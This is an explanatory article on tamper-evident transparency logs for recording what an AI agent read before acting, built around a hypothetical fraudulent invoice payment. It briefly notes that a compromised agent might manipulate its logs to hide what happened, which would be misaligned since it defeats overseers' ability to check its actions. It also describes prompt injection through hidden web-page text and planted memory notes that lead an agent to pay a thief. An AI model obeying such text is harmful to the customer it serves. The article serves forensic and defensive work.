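# Transparency logs for recording what an AI agent read before it acted

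## What does an agent read before it acts, and who would need a record of it?

A transparency log is a record that people can add to but cannot edit undetected, because outsiders can check mathematically that every old entry is still there and unchanged. Browser makers rely on such logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates, and software developers use them to publish signatures for their releases. The same technique could cover AI agents. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act on the results, for example to search the web, open files, send email or spend money. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) offers a similar working description and notes that the definition is not settled. What an agent does depends heavily on what it has just read, and much of that comes from people its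 owner has never met. A log for agents might therefore record both the agent's actions and the instructions, files, web pages, emails, tool results and stored memories it had read when it acted.

### An invoice and a changed bank account

In a hypothetical case, a software company runs a purchasing agent for a furniture maker. The software company is the operator, the party that runs the agent and usually holds its logs, and the furniture maker is its customer. The agent opens an email from a timber supplier with an invoice for €48,200, a line about a new bank account, and a link to a page on the supplier's website. The agent opens the page and finds the same account number. Its memory also contains a note, saved three weeks earlier, that this supplier is changing banks and that nobody needs to phone to confirm. The agent pays the invoice into the new account, which belongs to a thief, and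 the supplier remains unpaid.

The software around the model, called the harness, does a good deal of the work in this story. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, have each published a description of the loop that their harnesses run: Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, covers OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic covers its own loop in the documentation of its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The two match closely. Applied to the invoice, the loop goes like this:

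1. The harness assembles a context, which is everything supplied to the model for one step. At the start this means the standing instructions, a list of available tools, the saved note and the customer's request to settle the week's invoices.
2. The model produces some output from that context. The output is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "open the newest message from the timber supplier".
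3. The harness checks the tool call against its permission rules, then runs it or refuses it. After a refusal in Anthropic's version, the model gets a rejection message and usually tries another way or reports that it could not go on.
4. The harness adds the result, here the text of the email, to the context and calls the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model answers without asking for a tool.

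In Codex, every request carries the whole conversation so far, with the new material at the end. The email, the web page and the note were therefore all in the context when the model requested the payment. A record of what the agent read before paying has to cover that entire context, not just the last item to arrive.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the conversation in a long task nears that limit, the harness compacts it. Anthropic's SDK replaces the older messages with a summary, and the company warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, which Bolin describes as opaque. By the payment step, the supplier's email could therefore be one line of a summary, or part of a block of data that the operator cannot read.

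### Who controls what the model sees

The request a person types is only a small part of an agent's context. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar explains that much of the rest comes from the system prompt (the product's standing instructions), reusable guides called skills, project files and memory. These sources can contradict each other. Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own use of the company's coding agent and found single requests with conflicting instructions about whether to write comments in code.

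| What enters the context | Who controls it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| System message from the model's server | The model provider | General rules that the operator may never see |
| Standing instructions | The operator, sometimes the customer | "Pay approved suppliers on time" |
| Tool descriptions | The operator, or whichever outside firm offers the tool | The payment tool and its options |
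| The request | The customer | "Settle this week's invoices" |
| Emails and shared files | Their senders and authors | The supplier's email |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post or break in there | The page with the new account number |
| Memories | The agent, drawing on things it read earlier, and anyone who can edit the store | The note about not telephoning |
| Summaries of older steps | The harness or the model provider | Perhaps a shortened version of the email |

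Control is divided more finely than the table shows. Bolin writes that when Codex sends a request to OpenAI's servers, the server sets the order of the first three items in the final prompt (system message, tools, instructions) but supplies the content of only the system message. Outside tool providers can also change their list of tools mid-conversation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with agents under test. Their context came partly from the benchmark, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model provider, and reconstructing exactly what the agent saw was not trivial.

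Several rows of the table contain text by strangers, which an attacker can use for prompt injection. This is text written to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions instead of its user's. A thief might add a sentence to the supplier's web page, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to treat the new account as verified. Harnesses label the parts of a context, and in OpenAI's format each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But these labels don't stop a model from following injected instructions. An author at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by CyberScoop, points out that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

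*INFUSE* (2026) reports 41,824 attack runs against 19 models, built from 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. A substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded, and greater capability alone did not make models safer. The models rarely refused openly, so a user would often get no warning. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes that an attacker plants the text but cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. This matters for record-keeping because weeks may pass between the planting and the reading, and the text may be gone from the page by the time anyone investigates.

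A bad payment can also happen without prompt injection. The thief may have written a convincing email that gave a false account number but contained no instructions aimed at an AI. That email might have fooled a human clerk too. An investigator would want to see the email in either case.

### Three records, and the one that usually goes missing

The payment can leave three separate records. The action record shows that the agent sent €48,200 to a particular account on Monday at 9:14. The permission record shows that the customer let the agent pay approved suppliers up to €50,000 without asking a person. The context record shows the instructions, the email, the page and the note as they stood when the model requested the payment. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) similarly divides its forensic examination of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant,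 into what the agent could do, what it knew and what it did.

The invoice looks routine if an investigator sees only the agent's actions and permissions, because it came from an approved supplier and was below the limit. With the context record, the investigator could also see which item first introduced the new account number, and whether the note about not telephoning was there.

Ordinary debugging logs tend to record actions and permissions but not the context. Engineers write these logs to find out whether a tool call worked, how long it took and what it cost, and a few short fields are enough for that. A context is long, full of other people's private information, and different at every step. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used open standard for monitoring software, makes recording instructions, inputs and outputs opt-in, citing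 storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access controls.

Commercial products follow much the same pattern. Anthropic leaves monitoring off by default for agents built on its SDK. When a developer turns it on, it records the name of each tool, whether the harness allowed the call, and changes in the permission settings. Recording the content the agent reads and writes requires additional settings. If the monitoring server is unreachable, the harness by default drops the data without an error message and the agent keeps running. Anthropic's Cowork product also exports only metadata unless someone enables more.

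Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants come closer to a context record. According to Microsoft, they list the files, emails and other resources that Copilot used for a response, and flag any in which the system detected a prompt injection. However, they identify prompts and responses only by number, so an administrator has to open a separate Microsoft tool to read the text. A file can also keep the same identifier after someone edits it, so the identifier alone does not establish what the file contained when Copilot read it.

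Some agents keep far more. OpenClaw saves transcripts with every tool call and its result, though not the context as the harness assembled it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, argues that operators should store the full context in tamper-proof form, because manipulated context may exist only briefly and vanish after the incident. This is a judgement about what investigators will need, and the paper leaves open how much storage such records would require and how they would affect privacy.

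### Who would want the record, and whom they distrust

The operator wants to find the fault, and would also like to show that its software worked as designed. It has reason to doubt the supplier's account of what was in the email, and it cannot see everything the model provider put into the context. It may not be able to trust its own agent either. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might manipulate logs to hide what happened.

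The customer, who lost €48,200, distrusts the operator most, because the operator holds the logs and might be tempted to delete the page that shows a careless standing instruction. The operator can also suspect the customer, since someone at the furniture maker could have edited the agent's memory. The supplier, the injured third party, may have no contract with the operator and no right to see any records. It has to rely on the accounts of two companies that would each prefer to blame a break-in at the supplier's mailbox.

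An insurer that covers the loss distrusts its policyholder, who may get a payout by claiming that the attack was unforeseeable. A regulator sees many operators, each of which chooses what to disclose, and needs records it can compare. A court has to assume that any party before it might have altered the evidence. These parties have different needs. Pustozerova and colleagues list documentation, reproducing the incident, audits, liability and legal proceedings among the possible purposes of an incident report, and say that nobody has yet defined the precise goal.

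What the parties have in common is that the operator's word is not enough for them. Two cryptographic tools help with that.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. If the data changes, so does the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the operator gives the customer the hash of the supplier's email on Monday and produces a version with another account number on Friday, the customer can hash that version and see that the result does not match.

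A digital signature ties data to whoever holds a secret number, the private key. As a toy example, suppose the operator's private key is 7, its public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the hash of a log entry is 4. The operator raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key by raising 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone later changes the entry so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4 and fails. Real keys of this type have hundreds of digits, so nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

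Hashes and signatures don't stop an operator that keeps everything to itself from changing an entry, because it can write a new one, compute a new hash and sign again. To detect the change, someone else must already hold the old hash. A transparency log arranges this for millions of entries at a time using a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes.

### Unaltered, complete, explanatory

It is easy to hear "tamper-proof record" and assume more than the cryptography delivers. Three questions need separate answers.

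Is the record unaltered? Hashes, signatures and transparency logs address this one directly, and they do it well.

Hashes can't show that a record is complete, because an entry that was never made has no hash to check. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2025) described a flaw, since fixed, that let a user get Copilot to use a file's contents without the audit event naming the file. A transparency log would have preserved that event with the name still missing. In the invoice case, the operator could log the email and the web page, omit the memory, and pass every check for alteration.

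Specialists differ in emphasis on whether a record of what an agent read explains its action. Kirgis and colleagues write that only logs make it possible to see how and why an agent got its result, though they mean logs that cover the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its inputs. Gruber and Hilgert are more cautious, because identical inputs need not lead to identical behaviour, so even a full reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a single explanation. An investigator with a genuine and complete copy of the email, the page and the note would know that the model had received all three, but could not tell from the copy alone whether the agent would have paid without the note.

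## How does a transparency log make tampering visible?

If the furniture maker holds the hash of the supplier's email, the operator can't swap the email unnoticed. But an agent may read thousands of items a day, and no customer wants to collect a separate hash for each. A log gives outsiders one short hash that would change if any entry so far were altered. The oldest way to produce one is to make each entry's hash depend on the hash before it.

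### Hash chains and where they fall short

Suppose the operator logs eight items from Monday's payment run, and the supplier's email is the fourth. Write e1 to e8 for the hashes of the eight items. The chain starts with h1 = e1 and continues like this:

- h2 = SHA-256(h1 ‖ e2)
- h3 = SHA-256(h2 ‖ e3)
- and so on, up to h8 = SHA-256(h7 ‖ e8)

The computer joins the two hashes end to end, written as ‖, and hashes the result. If the operator edits the email, e4 changes, and so does every link from h4 to h8. A customer who wrote down h8 on Monday can recompute the chain on Friday and see that the last link no longer matches.

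Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linked records of this kind in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They worried that a timestamping service might take a bribe to backdate a document. If the service linked each timestamp to the ones before it, inserting another later would break the links. Their company, Surety, later printed a hash every week in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, where anyone with an old copy could look it up.

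Proofs from a chain are slow because they need a hash for every later entry. To show that the email belongs to the chain ending in h8, the operator has to hand over h3, the email and the hashes from e5 to e8. For an early entry in a log of a billion, the proof needs nearly a billion 32-byte hashes, or about 32 gigabytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) describes a working log of AI agents' actions and gives this as the reason for building it on a tree instead of a chain.

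The newest entry also has no protection, because no later hash depends on it. The operator can replace it, or delete the last fifty entries, and still have a valid chain. The operator can also rewrite an older entry and recompute every link after it, so the chain protects only the entries before the last hash that somebody else has kept.

In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey tackled a narrower version of this problem, how to protect entries made before a break-in. In their scheme, the logging machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted second machine keeps a copy. The logging machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for an entry, hashes the key to get the next key, and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who breaks in on Tuesday finds Tuesday's key but can't work out Monday's key or forge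 Monday's codes. This would help against the thief in the invoice case but not against the operator, which could have saved a copy of the first key.

A hash chain doesn't stop the operator from keeping two chains, one for the customer and one for the insurer. A Merkle tree doesn't prevent this either, but its proofs are small enough for outsiders to check routinely, and those checks can expose a second history.

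### Eight entries in a tree

Most of today's logs use the tree that three Google engineers specified for website certificates: Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, a document also known by its serial number, RFC 6962. It needs just two formulas. The bottom row of the tree holds one hash per entry, called a leaf:

- leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)

Every hash above that row covers the two hashes below it:

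- node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 ensure that a leaf and a node never come from the same input. Without them, an operator could join two leaves into 64 bytes and present those bytes as an entry, because both formulas would give the same result. A tree of eight real entries would then have the same top hash as a tree of four meaningless ones.

Real SHA-256 hashes are too long to follow on paper, but a toy version with two-digit hashes works the same way. To combine two hashes, take 3 times the left one plus 7 times the right one and keep the last two digits. Here is Monday's log, with made-up hashes for the eight entries:

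```
                       99
               /                \
             42                  39
          /      \            /      \
        65        21        19        26
       /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     12    47  18    81  33    60  29    77
     (1)  (2)  (3)  (4)  (5)  (6)  (7)  (8)
```

The entries are (1) the standing instructions, (2) the saved note about not telephoning, (3) the customer's request, (4) the supplier's email, (5) the web page, (6) the payment request, (7) the bank's confirmation and (8) the agent's closing message. The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, so the hash above it is 65. The top hash, 99, depends on all eight entries. In this toy example, changing any one leaf hash changes the top hash. But there are only a hundred possible hashes, so it would be easy, unlike with SHA-256, to find a different email that also hashes to 81.

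When the number of entries is not a power of two, the tree splits at the largest power of two below that number. Seven entries, for example, split into four and three. The number of entries therefore determines the shape of the tree.

### Proving that the email is in the log

The customer has the top hash, 99, and a copy of the email, and wants to know whether the email is entry 4. The operator sends an inclusion proof made up of three hashes, 18, 65 and 39. These are the neighbouring hashes that the customer needs to compute the top hash from the email.

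1. The customer hashes the email itself and gets 81.
2. It combines 18 and 81: 54 + 567 = 621, so the result is 21.
3. It combines 65 and 21: 195 + 147 = 342, so the result is 42.
4. It combines 42 and 39: 126 + 273 = 399, so the result is 99, which matches.

Now suppose the operator produces an email with a different account number, and its hash is 82. The same steps give 28, then 91, then 46. The customer knows that this is not the email in the log, and didn't have to see the other seven entries or trust the operator's arithmetic.

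Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. In Zhang's system, a proof from a log of 10,000 entries is 448 bytes, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes. A proof from a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, compared with up to 32 gigabytes for the hash chain.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that a tree could keep proofs small. Their proof for a log of 80 million events took about 3 kilobytes. Laurie and his co-authors describe their tree as essentially the same, except in how they handle trees that are not full.

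### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof shows only that one entry was in the log at one moment. The customer also wants to know that the operator has not replaced any entries since the customer last checked.

Say the customer saved the top hash just after the payment request, when the log had six entries. Six entries split into four and two, so the top hash combined 42 and 19: 126 + 133 = 259, shortened to 59. Later the operator publishes a log of eight entries with top hash 99. The consistency proof between the two logs is again three hashes: 42, 19 and 26. The customer makes two calculations with them.

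- For the old log, it combines 42 and 19 and gets 59, the top hash it saved.
- For the new log, it combines 19 and 26 to get 39, then 42 and 39 to get 99, the top hash the operator has just published.

The number 42 stands for entries 1 to 4, and 19 stands for entries 5 and 6. Because both numbers appear in both calculations, the first six entries must be identical in both logs, and only entries 7 and 8 are new. With real hashes, no set would satisfy both calculations if the operator had altered the saved note in between.

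The specification by Laurie and colleagues limits a consistency proof to one more hash than the number of levels in the tree. For a billion entries, that is at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes, no matter how many entries the operator has added since the customer last checked.

### Checkpoints and monitors

The customer holds the top hash, but to use it in a dispute, the customer must be able to show that it came from the operator. The operator therefore signs a short statement, called a checkpoint or signed tree head, that gives the time, the number of entries and the top hash. For Monday's log, it might read "9:20, 8 entries, 99". The statement includes the number of entries because that number determines the shape of the tree.

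Under the certificate rules, a log's operator must be able to supply a fresh checkpoint at any time, even when nobody has added an entry. This lets others distinguish a log that has no new entries from one whose operator is hiding them.

Checkpoints and proofs can confirm that an entry is in the log, but not that it should be there. A false entry with valid proofs can go unnoticed indefinitely unless somebody reads the log. A monitor downloads all the entries, rebuilds the tree, and compares the top hash with the one in the checkpoint, then repeats this for each new batch. In Certificate Transparency, a website's owner might run a monitor to look for certificates they never ordered. The furniture maker could hire a firm to look for payments to unfamiliar accounts, or for instructions in the agent's memory to skip a safety check.

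### Two histories, and the witnesses who expose them

The operator can still cheat in one way, by showing different trees to different parties, which is called a split view. Suppose it wants the insurer to believe that someone planted the note about not telephoning, because its policy covers that. It wants the customer to believe that there was no such note, because the customer might ask why the agent's memory was so easy to tamper with. It builds a second tree with a harmless note as entry 2, whose toy hash is 48 instead of 47. The top of this tree is 62 instead of 99. The operator signs both checkpoints, sends 99 to the insurer and 62 to the customer, and maintains both trees from then on.

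Neither party can detect the fraud alone, because every check described above succeeds for both. The signatures are genuine, the inclusion proofs verify, and each tree is consistent with its own earlier versions.

The customer and the insurer can detect this by comparing checkpoints. They will find two for the same log, both with 8 entries and the operator's signature but with different top hashes, which proves the operator's misconduct. If the sizes differ, they can demand a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which the operator can't produce. For the same reason, the operator can never merge the two histories again without being detected.

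Laurie and colleagues expected all of a log's users to compare checkpoints this way, which they called gossip, but they left the method to a later document. In the invoice case, nothing puts the customer and the insurer in contact. They may not know of each other, and both would need to know there was something to compare.

Witnesses make the comparison automatic. A witness is an independent party that remembers the latest checkpoint it has signed for each log. When the operator issues a new checkpoint, it sends it to the witness with a consistency proof from the old one. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof, then signs the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one. It doesn't read the entries, so it has little work to do. McPherrin mentions witnessing in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* as a way for different transparency logs to support one another.

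An honest witness that has signed 99 for eight entries will never sign 62 for eight entries. If the customer and the insurer accept only checkpoints with enough witness signatures, the operator needs dishonest witnesses to fool them both. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and a valid checkpoint needs *k* signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2*k* signatures between them, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. If there are five witnesses and three must sign, one corrupt witness could be enough. If four must sign, the operator has to corrupt three, but two witnesses that are offline at the same time would hold up every new checkpoint.

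Without witnesses or some other outside comparison, a signed log still depends on the honesty of whoever runs it. Zhang's system runs on the user's own machine and protects the log from the agent, but Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine can stop the logging program, edit the stored data and build a new tree. For a customer who suspects the operator, this gap matters more than anything the tree provides. Zhang lists secure hardware and outside copies of the top hash as future work.

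Witnesses also can't detect changes made to an entry before they first sign a checkpoint that covers it. If the agent reads the email at 9:10 and the first witnessed checkpoint that covers it comes at 10:00, the operator has fifty minutes to replace the email in the log without leaving a trace.

### A promise to include an entry is weaker than a proof

Certificate Transparency had a similar gap. A certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, wants to issue a certificate without waiting for a log to rebuild its tree. Under the 2013 rules, the log therefore immediately returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. Browsers reject certificates that lack these receipts, so the authorities have a strong reason to get them.

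Unlike an inclusion proof, a receipt contains only the log's signature and no path to a top hash, so it is valid even if the certificate never reaches the tree. The holder can ask for an inclusion proof after the merge delay, and if the log can't supply one, the receipt is evidence that the log didn't add the certificate within the promised time. Until then, a bad certificate may be in use while no monitor can see it.

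Logs sometimes break this kind of promise. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, gives 24 hours as the conventional merge delay and reports several incidents in which important logs missed their deadlines. Aas was writing for Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that also runs logs. Browsers can stop trusting a log that misses the deadline, which disrupts everyone who relied on it.

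Let's Encrypt has since turned to a newer design by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, which stores the tree as plain files that are cheap to serve. Such a log adds submissions to the tree in batches and returns the receipts for each batch only afterwards. The submitter waits slightly longer for a receipt, but there is no merge delay. McPherrin describes a year of tests with three of these logs, which handled all of Let's Encrypt's certificates, the majority of all publicly trusted certificates. The receipt can also give the entry's position in the tree, which makes the inclusion proof easier to fetch.

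A 24-hour promise would be nearly useless for the invoice, because the thief could empty the account within an hour. For an agent that spends money, the harness could instead hold the payment until it has an inclusion proof under a witnessed checkpoint. The local processing can be fast, as in Zhang's system, which handles a typical action in under 1.3 milliseconds. Collecting signatures from outside witnesses over the network takes longer, but a bank transfer can usually wait a few seconds. A coding agent that takes hundreds of small steps might not be able to wait that long for each one, so it could request proof only before risky steps.

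### How long the evidence stays good

A lawsuit over the €48,200 might last for years, and some of today's cryptography may be weak by then. What the customer would lose depends on which part of the cryptography fails.

| What the log establishes | What it rests on | What becomes possible if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| This email is the one behind entry 4 | Hash | Someone swaps in another email with the same hash |
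| Entry 4 is in the log with top hash 99 | Hashes | Someone builds a false path to 99 |
| The newer log contains the older one | Hashes | The operator rewrites old entries |
| The operator issued this checkpoint | Signature | An outsider forges a checkpoint, or the operator disowns a real one |
| Independent parties saw this checkpoint | Witnesses' signatures | The operator invents witnesses' approval |
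| The log promised to include an entry | Signature | Someone forges a receipt |

Hash functions can fail in two ways. In the milder failure, an attacker can make two new documents with the same hash. The attacker could then prepare two versions of an email, let the agent read one, and later help someone produce the other. In the worse failure, an attacker can take a document that somebody else has already logged and find a different one with the same hash. Only this second failure casts doubt on every old entry. The 2013 certificate rules allowed only one hash function, SHA-256. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, replaced those rules in 2021 with version 2.0, RFC 9162. In a draft of that version, Laurie made the hash function a setting, so a new log can use a different one.

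Signatures are now the more pressing worry. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which include newer signature methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

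Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from advice that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the agency told organisations to look for most elliptic curves, a family of methods that includes the widely used P-256 and Ed25519. It did not flag RSA, the older method behind the toy signature with the key 7. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The security researcher Steven Bellovin reads the advice similarly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, reports that Google's Chrome browser is withdrawing trust from P-256 keys in the certificates that authorities use to sign others, but still accepts 2,048-bit RSA keys there.

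None of this is official, and nobody outside a small circle knows what an attack would require. Soghoian (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026) reports that Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, with the caution that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advice.

The 2013 rules for transparency logs allow only two kinds of signature, P-256 and RSA with keys of at least 2,048 bits. If forging P-256 signatures became practical, someone could sign a false checkpoint and date it 2026. A dishonest customer could use it to frame the operator for presenting a split view, and a dishonest operator could claim that a real checkpoint was forged. Witness signatures would not settle the dispute if they used the same curve.

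The entries themselves would remain fixed. Anyone who kept the top hash could still show that the email matches it, because that calculation uses no signature. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention hash functions, so what they published gives no reason to doubt SHA-256, but it doesn't guarantee that SHA-256 is secure either. The NSA's list doesn't settle this, because it covers methods for signatures, certificates and key exchange, and a hash function on its own would not appear there.

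New logs can use a stronger signature from the start. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, with RSA or the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps, and NIST (2026) says it remains confident in those standards. But newer schemes are not always safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. Operators of a log that has to last for decades should expect to change its signature scheme more than once.

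Old records can survive such a change if someone enters their checkpoints in a new log in time. Suppose the operator signed Monday's checkpoint with P-256. In early 2027, it enters that checkpoint, with all its signatures, in a new log that uses ML-DSA and has its own witnesses. If P-256 becomes easy to forge in 2030, the customer can still show that the checkpoint existed in 2027, because a forger who can imitate the old signature can't insert anything into the 2027 log. If the operator waits until 2030, the new log proves nothing about 2026, because a forged checkpoint would look the same as a real one.

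Replacing a weak hash function takes more work than renewing a signature. Tobias Gondrom, Ralf Brandner and Ulrich Pordesch describe both procedures for long-term archives in *Evidence Record Syntax* (2007). To renew a signature, an archive needs only the old proof. To renew a hash, it has to hash every document again with the new function, because a new hash of the old hash would still depend on the weak function to link it to the document. The operator would therefore need the full email, web page and note. If the operator had deleted the email by then, the customer would have to find another copy or accept that the old hash no longer proves what the email contained.

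## What do certificates, signed software and SBOMs teach about such logs?

Transparency logs already run on a large scale for website certificates (Certificate Transparency) and software signatures (Sigstore). Two related practices, in-toto and the software bill of materials (SBOM), have no log of their own, but like a context record they document what went into something. In-toto is a format for signed records of each step in making a piece of software, and an SBOM is a list of a program's components. All four rely on people for work that cryptography can't do, such as rejecting unlogged items or reading the entries, and an agent log would too.

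### How browsers made certificate logging compulsory

In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates, which can help an attacker impersonate a website. Website owners had no list where they could look for certificates they hadn't ordered until Certificate Transparency logs gave them one. The logs let people find wrong certificates after they are issued but don't directly prevent their issuance, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains.

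Browser makers took about ten years to phase in their refusal of unlogged certificates:

- In January 2015, Chrome began to require logging for extended validation certificates, which involve extra identity checks. Under Google's policy for Chrome, an unlogged certificate lost its special status, but visitors saw no warning.
- In June 2016, Chrome extended the rule to all new certificates from Symantec. The previous September, Google had found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested.
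- In October 2016, the Google Chrome team announced that it wanted logging for every new public certificate. It later revised the timetable to suit other browsers, and the rule took effect for certificates issued after 30 April 2018.
- Apple followed on 15 October 2018, according to DigiCert, a certificate authority.
- Firefox joined in February 2025. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told developers that connections would now fail without what amounts to two log receipts.

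Chrome's rule mattered most. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency policies diverge with Apple's update* (2021) points out that Chrome's policy in effect binds every public website because Chrome has so many users.

The obvious candidate to refuse an unlogged agent action is whoever would carry it out. In the invoice case, the furniture maker's bank could decline an agent's payment request unless it came with an inclusion proof. But the bank has little reason to ask for one, because it accepts the same payment from a person, and an agent that uses a person's login may look just like that person. A few browser makers could impose a rule on the whole web because almost everyone reaches it through their products. Agents reach banks, shops and mail servers through many different harnesses, so no small group of companies could impose a similar rule on them.

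The harness could block unlogged tool calls, but the operator controls the harness. An insurer may be better placed to require logging, since it could make logging a condition of cover. That would give the operator a reason to log everything, though the insurer would enforce the condition only after a loss.

### Who would recognise a wrong entry?

A certificate is short and public, and it names the website it is for. The site's owner knows which certificates they ordered, so in principle they can quickly spot one they didn't order.

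Even a specialist can miss a wrong certificate in the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the IP address of Cloudflare's service for looking up website names. Fina said it had made them for internal testing. All twelve were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs a monitor that warns customers about wrong certificates, but it learned of these from outsiders in September 2025. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Its staff also could not keep up with the volume of alerts, so it had left them off for some of its domains.

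Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 do not, so Fina could have issued unlogged certificates that some of those programs would still have accepted.

In an agent's log, who could spot a problem depends on the entry. The timber supplier would see immediately that the account number in the invoice was not its own, so it would be the best monitor for that payment, but it has no right to see the operator's records. The furniture maker might notice a strange note in the agent's memory, if it looked. For most web pages and search results, nobody has a list of what the agent ought to have read.

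The two kinds of log also differ in what counts as a wrong entry. A certificate from a hacked authority should not exist at all, but the entry for the thief's web page is accurate because the agent did read that page, and deleting it would make the record worse. A monitor would have to judge the content of a correct entry, which is much harder than comparing a name with a list.

### Sigstore and the value of reading the log

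Software developers have long signed their releases so that users can detect tampering, but they had to protect a private key for years, and some lost theirs or let it leak. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets them use a key once and throw it away:

1. The developer, or the build system working for them, logs in to an identity provider such as GitHub and gets a token confirming who they are.
2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
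3. The tool signs the hash of the release and discards the private key.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signing and returns an inclusion proof.
5. A user's software later checks the signature, the identity and the proof, and checks that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

Large distributors have adopted this type of signature. Sigstore lists as users Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs, and the main package collections for Python and Java. NVIDIA uses Sigstore to sign AI models.

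Sigstore released a redesigned log, Rekor v2, in October 2025. Its *Rekor v2 GA* (2025) describes a cheaper design that stores the tree in tiles and adds entries in batches, much as the newer certificate logs do, so a signer waits a few seconds for the proof. The redesign also reduced the entry types to two and removed the search index. The log does not store attestations, the signed statements about how a piece of software was made, so publishers are meant to keep these next to the software.

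An agent log would probably likewise store hashes and leave the long texts somewhere else. For software, the package collection is a good place for the texts, since users go there anyway and it is separate from the developer. An agent's operator would by default keep the texts in its own storage, and could lose the supplier's email.

Rekor v2 also has witnessing built in, which the developers enabled a month after the October launch, according to Sigstore's release notes. Sigstore had planned to make v2 the default. According to its *Rekor evolution*, however, the public service will now stay with the old version for the foreseeable future, because v2 requires changes to users' software and the move to post-quantum signatures will require further changes. Anyone who wants v2 has to opt in. A new agent log could avoid this problem by including witnesses from the start, before thousands of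 programs depend on its format.

Witnesses never read a log's entries, so someone else has to check them. In *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes its work on rekor-monitor, a program that checks Rekor for unexpected uses of a developer's identity. The article gives the example of an attacker who takes over a Python developer's account. The attacker can sign a malicious release, and Rekor will record it like any other. If the developer runs the monitor, they get an alert and can respond quickly. Trail of Bits concludes that the log loses much of its security benefit if nobody monitors it. Developers can now run the monitor from their own GitHub accounts. At the time of the article, a hosted service that simply sends alerts was only a possible next step.

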